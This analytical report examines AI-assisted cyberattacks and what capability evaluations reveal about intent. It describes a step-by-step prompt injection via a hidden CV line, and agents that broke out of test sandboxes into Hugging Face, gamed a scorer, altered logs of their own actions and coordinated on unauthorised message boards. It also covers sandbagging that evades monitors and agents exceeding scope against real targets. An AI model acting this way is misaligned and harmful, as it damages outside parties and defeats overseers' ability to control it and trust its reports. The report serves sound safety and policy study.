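| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
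| Reported incidents | 5 | 27 | 80 | 177 |
| Incidents in which AI did attack work | 0 | 0 | 13 | 79 |

In 197 of the 289 incidents, AI only assisted a person. It was semi-autonomous in 67 and ran on its own in 25. The increase since 2024 is steep, but part of it could come from security companies looking harder for AI and writing about it more often.

Each incident has an evidence grade. For the 146 "confirmed" incidents, the model provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that the attacker used AI and has direct evidence, such as recovered prompts. The 110 "strong" incidents depend on a credible inference, for example from code that looks machine-written. The evidence for the remaining 33 "suspected" incidents is thin or second-hand. The grades measure only confidence that AI was involved, so the attacker's motive may be unknown even in a "confirmed" incident.

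Only 57 of the incidents were reported by two or more independent publishers, so most of the record depends on one organisation's account. The list also includes frauds with cloned voices and faked video calls, which don't require system access, so it is not a count of attacks by agents. It can't be used to calculate a base rate either, because it leaves out honest uses of the same tools.

### Google's fully automated attack

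Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on 16 November, describes what the company's analysts believe is the first cyberattack that AI ran from start to finish. The system compares widely used software before and after a security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, and writes and runs an attack that exploits it (Otto, 2026, *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*). Data from victims pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education.

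A person still had to build and start the system, even if nobody took part in the intrusions. Mancini (2026), in *Google: 'The era of autonomous attacks has arrived'*, reports that the threat level Google announced, "Stage 5", involves at least one human operator. The decision to launch such a system against other people's websites matters more for judging intent than whether anyone watched it work.

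Much of the system could have been useful to defenders, who also study updates and test whether their own servers are vulnerable. Investigators found better evidence of purpose in its other scripts, which installed backdoors on websites and in one case deleted the backdoors of rival attackers. A defender might well delete an intruder's backdoor but wouldn't install a new one. The evidence of who was responsible was weaker. The attribution to Russian speakers is based on comments in the code, and Google didn't name a group or a state.

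Otto adds that Google saw attackers use PentAGI and CAIRN, two open-source harnesses for offensive security work, against a US aerospace organisation and targets across Asia. Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) advises on defending against intruders who use similar penetration-testing harnesses. Still, finding one of these programs on a computer is weak evidence of a crime. Published reports link only 14 of the 154 open-source offensive harnesses in Miessler's index to real attacks, and 7 to confirmed breaches. Attackers may have used more of them without anyone noticing.

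### Whether skill still identifies the attacker

Investigators have traditionally taken a sophisticated operation as a sign of state backing and a crude one as the work of amateurs or petty criminals, according to CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*. Anthropic now argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation". It cites a lone hacktivist, scattered criminals and a state spy, who all ran campaigns against many victims. A year earlier, those campaigns would have needed teams of skilled people.

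Researchers outside Anthropic found a case that supports this. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* describes an analysis by the research group OALABS of more than 1,000 agent sessions. The attacker had copied stolen agent installations onto someone else's server, and the server's owner found them and gave the files to OALABS. His requests were often vague, but Claude filled in the technical details, and he breached at least 14 companies. Such attacks may not require much money either. IBTimes UK's *'It's Not Script Kiddie Stuff'* (2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used autonomous agents to breach more than 100 company websites, at a headline cost of $50.

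But in the 14-company case, the attacker's lack of skill was still visible in his sessions with Claude. He asked it to edit a CV containing his full name and education history, and later confirmed his home internet address to it. A suspected ShinyHunters affiliate similarly left servers and passwords exposed. The companies they attacked would have seen competent intrusions, so Anthropic's claim is more convincing for investigators who have only the victim's logs than for those who can read the prompts.

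State groups may also use AI to get further ahead. SecurityWeek reported in September 2026 that Google had seen one Chinese group experimenting with an automated system for breaking into networks and working inside them. Anthropic based its claim on cases it had selected, and didn't test it by having investigators attribute a representative set of attacks, with and without AI.

The evidence is good enough to show that technical quality alone doesn't indicate a state sponsor. Anthropic based its attributions on languages, online names, characteristic methods and choice of targets. The company suggests that intent is now the main difference between state and criminal attackers. If so, investigators can no longer use technical quality as an indirect clue to purpose, even though purpose now matters more for telling the two groups apart.

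### What the published record leaves out

Providers choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" and were the most notable it had found. They are probably also clearer than most, since a company is more likely to publish a case with a ransom note than one where it never worked out what the user wanted. Mancini reported that Google used the announcement of its November findings to promote its own defence products.

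Each provider also sees only its own service. In its account of GTG-1002, Anthropic says it could observe the use of Claude but not everything the operators did elsewhere. Some attackers deliberately avoid monitoring by commercial services. SiliconANGLE reported in September 2026 that one had moved its prompting into compromised cloud environments. The automated system in Google's report partly used models that its operators hosted themselves, so no provider could have banned an account for that part of the work.

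Evidence of purpose can also come late. In the 14-company case, the attacker usually claimed to be doing authorised testing or security research, and Help Net Security reports that Claude and Codex together raised only ten policy blocks in more than 1,000 sessions. Most came when he asked how to make money from data he had already stolen. A safeguard that relies on this kind of evidence will rarely prevent the theft, but earlier intervention must be based on steps that honest testers also take. The published cases don't help much in deciding when to intervene, because they leave out honest testers whose sessions looked just as suspicious.

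## What capability evaluations can and cannot show about intent

Developers test a model's hacking ability before release, when there are no ransom notes, victims or user accounts to examine. These capability evaluations mainly consist of puzzles, exploit-writing benchmarks, simulated networks and searches for unknown flaws. The results help developers decide how carefully to guard the model but contain no information about the people who will use it.

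### Capture-the-flag puzzles

In a capture-the-flag challenge, the evaluator hides a secret string (the flag) behind a vulnerable program or encryption, and the agent succeeds by recovering it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a safety report published in July, describes a set of 63 challenges in which the agent gets a Linux computer with common attack tools and a harness for running commands. OpenAI chose challenges that an earlier model had rarely solved, but GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the July release, scored 96.7%.

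On an easier set of puzzles, scores rose from 27% for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025). By September 2026, when it released GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had retired even the harder puzzles. A test can't distinguish between strong models once they all get nearly full marks.

Puzzles leave out most of an intrusion. Each has a solution that somebody put there, and the agent doesn't have to pick a victim, avoid a security team or use what it finds. CVE-Bench, which OpenAI retired at the same time, is a little closer to a real attack because the agent has to find and exploit a flaw in a web application from outside, without the source code or a description of the flaw.

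### Exploit-writing benchmarks

An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a system do something its owner hasn't allowed. ExploitGym tests whether an agent can write one for a known flaw. In each of its 869 challenges, the agent receives the program's source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. The agent must run its own code on the target and retrieve a flag, and a second AI system checks that it used the intended flaw. The agent gets no credit for partial progress. Astra scored 42.4%, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) gives 48.5% for GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra that OpenAI tuned for security work and released in November.

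ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The agent sees the code before and after the repair, but no working attack, and earns credit for intermediate steps. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that this score may be inflated, because Astra's training data may have included old flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled and used a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still did much better than Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws.

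These benchmarks begin after someone has found the flaw. A real intruder would also need to find an organisation that runs the vulnerable version, reach the machine, and get something useful from it.

Scores from different dates may not be comparable even when the benchmark has the same name. besthub.dev's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks* gives a June 2026 ExploitGym score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber. In August, OpenAI reported that the next version, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did better on ExploitGym, but Bot Mutiny gives the newer model only 32.1%. OpenAI had switched to a new implementation of the test in the meantime, which probably explains the apparent decline.

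### Simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent has to carry out a whole intrusion. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network. GPT-5.6 Sol completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts. AISI concluded that Sol could attack at least small, weakly defended business networks if it already had access to the network and somebody had directed it to attack.

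Zero Energy, the AI Security Institute's hardest range, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs, as Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) also reports. The fastest took 5 hours 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing.

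Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three important limits on this result. AISI had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave the model a head start. The missing security team may matter most, because an intruder who sets off an alarm on a real network could lose access within minutes. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive capability, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time on its small network-attack tasks but only 52% on tasks that involve evasion.

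### Searches for unknown flaws

The most open-ended tests give an agent real, current software and ask it to find a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't know about. OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel, along with standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. They supervised for safety but weren't allowed to offer ideas. Astra built a working attack on the browser in 29 hours. The experts then discovered that their copy lacked some of the public release's protections, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official version. It also went from an ordinary user's account to full control of the operating system within 12 hours.

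Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark covers a wider range of software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra's success rate was 63% on Easy challenges, 30% on Medium and 39% on Hard, and that neither model solved any Elite challenges.

Success here is strong evidence of ability, since nobody could have supplied the answer in advance, although the source code helped considerably. The experts' task ended with a working exploit and did not include choosing a target.

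### OpenAI's High and Critical ratings

OpenAI converts these results into ratings under its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A model rated High for cybersecurity removes an existing bottleneck to large-scale cyber operations. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice.

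There are also two ways to reach Critical. Without human help, a model might find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many critical systems hardened with extra protections. Or it might plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. In July, OpenAI rated Sol High but not Critical, partly because Sol did not produce a working critical-severity exploit for any of the hardened software in the test. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, announced the first Critical rating, for Astra. GPT-6 Cyber received the same rating in November.

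Neither definition includes a test score, so OpenAI has to decide what counts as "many" systems and how hardened they must be. Its published examples for Astra include complete attacks on one browser and one operating system, but Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Both findings can be right because the targets and conditions differed. However, an assessor who read "many" more strictly might have kept Astra at High.

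Neither definition refers to what anyone wants to do with the model. OpenAI would rate a model Critical if it met the definition of Critical, even if every user worked on a hospital security team.

### Willing or able?

Some published percentages look like capability scores but measure something else. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* reported how often its models completed one set of advanced security requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or getting past a login. Daybreak is OpenAI's programme for approved defenders. Its Blue tier removes the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests, and its Red tier offers specialised models.

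| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

OpenAI designed the evaluation to measure refusals. It records how often a model will respond to such a request, not whether the resulting code would work against a real system. So although GPT-5.6-Cyber scored more than 60 times as high as Sol, the evaluation doesn't show that it is more than 60 times as good at hacking.

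The first two rows are both for Sol, which would complete 15 of 1,000 requests with the filters on and 20 with them off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built by training Sol further, would complete 950. The filters therefore account for very little of the difference on this set, and nearly all of the refusals come from Sol itself. Part of the further training was meant to improve the model's skills, so the completion rates alone can't rule out that Sol was unable to do the work, but the capability tests in the same announcement can.

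| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced requests completed | 2.0% with Daybreak Blue | 95.0% |
| Writing exploits for known flaws (ExploitGym) | | Better |
| Finding new flaws and judging their severity | | Better |
| Finding flaws and writing reports | Better | |
| Writing harder browser exploits (ExploitBench, 300 turns) | Better | |
| OpenAI's cybersecurity rating | High | High |

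Sol won two of the four tests, including the harder exploit-writing one. If it lacked the ability, it should have lost all four by a wide margin. OpenAI attributes the result on reports to GPT-5.6-Cyber sometimes writing shorter, less detailed ones. The Next Web similarly concluded that the specialised model is better at a narrow offensive task but not at every related task. Sol also did better than the older GPT-5.5-Cyber at finding flaws and writing reports, even though GPT-5.5-Cyber completed over 28 times as many of the advanced requests.

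In this report's terms, a completion rate is a propensity. It depends on the requests in the test, so a rate of 2.0% here doesn't mean Sol refuses 98% of ordinary security work. The rate also doesn't measure users' intentions, because OpenAI assembled the requests itself.

A more capable model can be less likely to comply with disallowed requests. Astra is much more capable than Sol, but in OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get past safeguards, it refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for Sol.

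### What a high score implies

A high score shows that harm is possible. If an agent can break into a hardened browser in a laboratory, someone with the same agent, similar resources and no effective safeguards could probably do it elsewhere. Such a result is often alarming, but it describes only what would happen if somebody tried.

It can't identify the people who will try. Suppose that a model has 10,000 users and five are criminals. The chance that a randomly chosen user is a criminal is 0.05%. The developer then runs a new test and finds that the model can write working exploits. By Bayes' rule, the updated chance is

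P(criminal | capable model) = P(criminal) × P(capable model | criminal) ÷ P(capable model).

All 10,000 people use the same model, so a criminal is as likely as anyone else to have a capable one. The last two terms are equal and cancel, so the chance is still 0.05%. To change that estimate, the developer would need evidence that differs between honest and criminal users, such as their targets or what they do with stolen data.

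A user's choice of model might be evidence of intent. A criminal might seek out the model with the best exploit-writing score, but professional testers would seek it out for the same reason. The developer can't tell from the score alone which group grew faster, so it can't tell whether criminals now make up a larger share of the model's users.

Capability evaluations also cannot show the developer's aims. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to write exploits and says it did so to help defenders, but a criminal group could train a model with identical scores for use in extortion. Evidence of the developer's purpose would have to come from elsewhere, such as who is allowed to use the model and what happens to the flaws it finds.

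A capability score does not predict how often misuse will occur. The number of successful attacks is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that get past the safeguards, multiplied by the share of those that work. A capability evaluation provides evidence about only the last factor, and only under laboratory conditions. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts in a year, the safeguards stop 90% of them, and half of the rest succeed, resulting in 50 successful attacks. If a better model made every remaining attempt succeed, there would be 100. If the developer also improved the safeguards to stop 99% of attempts, there would be 10, even though the model had become more capable.

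AISI notes that its Zero Energy results don't reflect how the models perform with safeguards on, as they would be in public use. Android Central reported that OpenAI blocked exploit creation for Astra's users at launch, despite the model's perfect score on ExploitBench. Harm that occurs without a malicious user also needs separate tests. In an OpenAI test of whether models stay within scope, Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, while the more capable Astra never did.

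### Why a low score can mislead

A low score often means only that the model didn't do the task in that test, not that it couldn't. Refusals can cause this, as Sol's 2.0% completion rate shows. An evaluator who counted Sol's refusals of those requests as failures would badly underestimate what it can do. This is why AISI and others turn safeguards off when they measure capability.

An agent's score also depends on the resources it is given. On ExploitBench, raising the limit from 300 to 600 turns narrowed the gap between Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, so a ranking based on the shorter test partly reflects how efficiently each model uses its turns. A better harness can have a similar effect, as in the programming comparison described earlier. An attacker with more time or money than the evaluator may achieve more with the same model.

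Evaluation scores are sometimes wrong because of grading errors. SEC-bench Pro tests whether agents can discover flaws in JavaScript engines. OpenAI found that the benchmark's public grader couldn't reliably trace a crash to the right part of the code, which limited how high agents could score. The company added another agent to check the cause of each crash.

Making a test safer can also make it less realistic. The AI Security Institute used to give agents internet access in some tests because real attackers have it. It imposed tighter controls after agents went outside their task and acted against real people, as its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains. OpenAI likewise now keeps the ExploitGym environment offline. These precautions are sensible, but an agent that can't look anything up may score lower than it would if an attacker gave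 it internet access.

Sandbagging, in which a model scores below its real ability, is the hardest possibility to exclude. OpenAI reports that in adversarial tests, where researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, the model could strategically underperform without its monitors detecting it. This isn't evidence that Astra held back in its ordinary cyber evaluations, but it does mean that a clean monitoring record can't fully establish that a low score is genuine.

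High scores on capability evaluations are more informative than low ones. One verified attack on current software proves that the model can do it at least once, but even after many failures, an attack might have succeeded with a better harness, a longer run or a more cooperative model.

### The argument for regulating by capability

The best argument for restricting a model because of its test scores is that users can easily hide their purpose. Attackers in Anthropic's reports hid theirs behind cover stories and stolen accounts, in several cases until after they had taken the data. Capability evaluations can be run before anyone uses the model, so a user's cover story can't affect the results. Such restrictions may still seem unfair, because test scores don't show what a user intends.

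OpenAI has acted on this reasoning. In December 2025, it began planning as though each new model might reach a High rating. In August 2026, it said it couldn't rule out a Critical rating for the unfinished Astra. It then delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, without needing to identify a malicious user first. The safeguards also applied inside the company, where the risks included the model itself taking unauthorised actions. In that case, there would be no user whose intent could be assessed.

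The possible scale of the harm strengthens the case. OpenAI's scenarios for Astra include a self-spreading attack on widely used software and an intrusion into the financial system that costs billions of dollars. Even one malicious user in a million might be too many, and no method of judging intent is likely to be accurate enough to prevent that.

Potential victims can also make some decisions from capability evidence alone. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre responded to the Zero Energy results with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which argues that progress in AI models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. A company that needs to repair its servers can start without knowing who might attack them.

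### Why defenders object

Defenders reply that they need the same capability, because a model that can't write an exploit is less useful for deciding which flaws are urgent. For example, GPT-6 Cyber showed that 30 known problems in the Firefox browser were more severe than previously reported. It also found 81 new flaws that Mozilla, the browser's maker, classed as high severity, and Mozilla soon began releasing fixes. A rule denying everyone access to such a model would have left those flaws for somebody else to find.

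Restrictions already hinder honest work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had met high refusal rates across the leading models. In OpenAI's product announcement, Jared Atkinson of the security company SpecterOps, an early customer, said that GPT-5.6-Cyber took less than a day to finish work that earlier models hadn't resolved after weeks of occasional effort. This is a customer's endorsement, but it gives some idea of what a defender without access might lose.

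Attackers may also turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. A rule that restricted only closed models could leave defenders who obeyed it with no advantage over criminals who ran open ones.

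This objection is stronger against a ban than against a rule that tightens safeguards as capability rises. OpenAI's Critical rating led to a delay and then to limited access, with advanced security work reserved first for a small group of testers and later for approved defenders. The open-weight gap can even support such a restriction, because a head start of a few months helps if defenders use it to fix flaws. GPT-5.6-Cyber alone found more than 400 flaws in one popular operating-system kernel that could let an intruder gain higher privileges. Whether the head start is long enough depends on how quickly the kernel's maintainers can fix them and how many defenders get access in that time.

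## Harm without a malicious user

An agent can act like an intruder even when its user means no harm. An outsider may hijack it, or it may exceed its instructions while pursuing a legitimate goal. In either case, the agent may steal credentials and copy data, so the same kind of evidence that exposed the criminals described earlier could implicate an innocent user.

### How prompt injection works

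A model receives the user's request and everything the agent has read as one long text. The harness can label the parts, but the model may still follow an instruction that arrives in the wrong one. Suppose a recruiter wants an agent to summarise fifty job applications:

1. One applicant hides a line in a CV, worded as an instruction to forward the other applications to an outside address.
2. The recruiter, who knows nothing about the line, asks for the summaries.
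3. The harness opens each CV and adds its contents to the prompt.
4. The model treats the hidden line as part of the job and returns a tool call to send an email.
5. The harness sends the email from the recruiter's account, with the recruiter's permissions.

As with the planted line in the backup log, the malicious intent belongs to the outsider, in this case the applicant. A log that includes what the agent read would help show this, because the hidden line would appear just before the email and nothing in the recruiter's request explains the email. The log wouldn't be conclusive, though, since a dishonest recruiter could have planted the line as an excuse.

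Criminals already use prompt injection. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic lists prompt injection of OpenClaw installations among common opportunistic attacks, alongside mass scanning for vulnerable devices. GTG-50020, the Russian-speaking criminal mentioned earlier, used it to extract credentials from an AI vendor's evaluation sandbox. The vendor did not share the criminal's purpose. The Cline case also involved a bot compromised by prompt injection.

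An injection can come from an AI agent as well as from a person. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes an agent that tried to plant malicious instructions where other AI systems might pick them up and follow them. The agent was trying to solve a security puzzle, and nobody had told it to plant them.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

In July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved homicide and included a police tip form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model's tip, which began "I may have information regarding this case." The tip then mentioned seeing someone who matched the description, although the page didn't describe a suspect. The model left the name and contact fields empty.

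Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it hadn't ruled out submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. Anthropic discovered the submission on 28 September and notified the police on 7 or 8 October (accounts differ). The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic thinks the model that sent the false tip about a killing was apparently just producing example content, though this assessment could change. The model left the contact fields blank and chose the page at random, which fits that explanation, and the false lead served no apparent goal. Detectives might suspect a person who sent the same tip of protecting the killer.

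The tip was one of several incidents the company disclosed together. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four categories. Claude models submitted sensitive forms, exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a web-fetching tool. Some cases involved federal, state or local government websites.

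In one incident, an Anthropic researcher was working on a statistics project with Claude Mythos 5. The model found an access token in a state agency's public dashboard and used it to search the agency's database without paying the fee. In another incident, Claude Mythos Preview couldn't reach a university's online tool it needed for a scientific analysis, and ended up running commands on the university's server. Both tasks were ordinary research, and someone reading only the requests made to the model would see no sign of an intrusion.

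Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning working around a restriction when the task can't be completed as given. It considers the real-world impact minimal, but it has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour. Its new tooling blocked every described case in the company's tests, which is encouraging but is little evidence that it would block shortcuts nobody has seen yet.

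Anthropic had already begun tightening its controls. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's incident in July 2026 was much larger. While the company was running the exploit-writing benchmark ExploitGym with reduced safeguards, its agents broke out of their test environment and into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, this was an unintended by-product of attempts to solve the evaluation.

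The first signs came in May, during training. One agent had a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it couldn't reach, and it tried to get internet access through an internal store of software packages. Four days later, another agent left a note in the same store asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and replied, and the store became a message board for agents that were supposed to work separately.

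An internal team at OpenAI saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. An alert on 27 June led responders to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised them that they didn't need to stop it. After an outage in early July, OpenAI took the store offline and repaired it. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

The evaluator METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research investigated what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July. Within hours, they found a way to work out the benchmark's flags without solving the challenges. They also read the benchmark's published paper and believed the automatic scorer would reject a flag obtained by cheating. Much of their later work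 went into making the cheating look legitimate.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, most commonly to learn how the scorer worked so they could trick it. They used account credentials exposed on the internet and previously unknown flaws to run code on dozens of the company's servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the agents had no need to trick it.

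Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents four days later. In the meantime, an investigator could reasonably have suspected a criminal gang. Some agents even tried to alter records of their own actions, and such concealment is normally good evidence of bad intent. Greenblatt reports that the agents were mainly trying to fool the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

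OpenAI identifies four patterns of behaviour that contributed:

- **Reward hacking.** The agents used unintended shortcuts to earn a higher score. Training had rewarded some complex forms of cheating, which may have made them more likely.
- **Persistence on seemingly impossible tasks.** OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in its version of the benchmark. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.
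- **Unauthorised communication.** OpenAI believes this grew out of training in which it had taught agents to work together.
- **Adopting other agents' goals.** One agent wrote in its reasoning that it shouldn't do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm". Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued.

The last pattern resembles prompt injection, because an agent accepted an instruction from a source with no authority to give it. Other agents read the board, called the activity unethical and declined to take part.

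The people running the tests had also left out safeguards that OpenAI used elsewhere, including monitors that examine a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It made this estimate in hindsight, and the METR and Redwood investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. The company is also changing its training to reward models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

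### How often agents leave their scope

In a demanding test, AISI ran seven models on simulated networks in 122 runs, with internet access on and the developers' cyber classifiers off. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, which gives a rough rate for this test. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

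| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The 21% rate (nine of 43) is not a reliable estimate of how often Mythos 5 would overstep in other sessions. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the rules. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left instructions and accounts online that later agents found and used. Faulty prompts don't explain every case, though, because agents also overstepped in some runs where they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

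Similar incidents looked much rarer when Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts. It found only four, all in cybersecurity evaluations that a misconfiguration had connected to the internet. But most of the transcripts aren't evidence of restraint. A first scan found signs of internet access in only 9.2 million, and an agent without internet access can't attack an outside company.

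To compare models under the same conditions, Anthropic built simulations based on the incidents. One was a puzzle whose only solution lay outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models took such actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. They may therefore be less likely to harm a real target than the 30% rate suggests, or they may readily assume that a target is fake.

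All these rates come from settings that make the behaviour more likely, with an instruction to attack something, weakened safeguards and often a task with no permitted solution. In September, Anthropic judged the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But the statistics project and the scientific analysis that it reported a month later weren't cyberattacks, so milder versions can evidently occur in everyday work. Tests built around impossible puzzles can't measure how often they occur there.

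An organisation can reduce the risk of such harm without knowing how often it occurs. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI advised customers of its security models to specify which systems and actions are authorised and to enforce those limits with technical permissions.

### Mistake or pursuit of a goal?

Whether an agent meant to break into a company has been studied most closely in one of Anthropic's four incidents. Mythos 5 had to hack a fictional company and had been told that it had no internet access. It did have access, and it published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems installed it, apparently all belonging to security companies that scan new uploads. One system leaked its credentials, and the model used them to enter its owner's database.

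The instructions are the first reason to call this an error. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation, and the model repeatedly wrote that it was. The prompts in these evaluations also didn't define which systems were in scope. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise. A contractor with equally bad instructions might make the same assumption.

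The behavior seems goal-directed because the agent kept changing its methods while its objective stayed the same. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register on PyPI. It tried many providers, looked for a phone number to register with one of them, and then looked for money to pay for the number. In AISI's test, after someone publicly challenged an agent's proposed code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. Someone who knew only the agent's objective could have predicted that it would try again after each obstacle, which would be much harder to predict from a single misunderstanding.

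An agent can be both goal-directed and mistaken in the same run. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a goal and were mistaken about how the scorer worked. Pursuing that goal doesn't imply malice, since people had assigned it.

A model's account of its reasons is not conclusive evidence of its intent. In July, Anthropic attributed the incidents largely to the models' belief that they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation and admitted that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. When investigators paused the PyPI run and asked Mythos 5 about real-world harm, it acknowledged the possibility in 13% of answers, and in 27% when they described the answer as a private note.

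A better test is to change the situation and see whether the behaviour changes. If the cause is a false belief, correcting the belief should stop the action. Anthropic did this by editing the transcripts at particular points and rerunning the models from there.

| What investigators added | Expected if the model was simply mistaken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Strong hints that the internet was real | It stops | Mythos 5 wrote far more often that the target might be real, but acted outside the sandbox about as often as before |
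| A plain statement that the machine was on the public internet | It stops | Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
| Clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It stops | Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often |
| A reminder to stay in scope | It stops and doesn't resume | Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but 40% if it came three turns earlier |

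Misread permission explains Opus 4.7's behaviour well, because evidence about permission changed what the model did, but it explains Mythos 5's behaviour poorly. When separate copies of Mythos 5 saw each piece of evidence from the run alone, they judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run, the model clearly did so for about 1%. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and uses the word "recklessness" for the model's willingness to continue despite possible harm. That word seems about right for the behaviour, as recklessness in a person falls somewhere between an honest mistake and a deliberate wrong.

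The fading effect of the reminder suggests that the model's own recent actions also contribute to its misbehaviour, because they are part of the text it continues from. A few more turns of attacking seem to outweigh an instruction to stop, which Anthropic calls a "momentum effect". This effect also limits what the experiment can show, because the edited transcripts already contained misbehaviour that the model may have continued.

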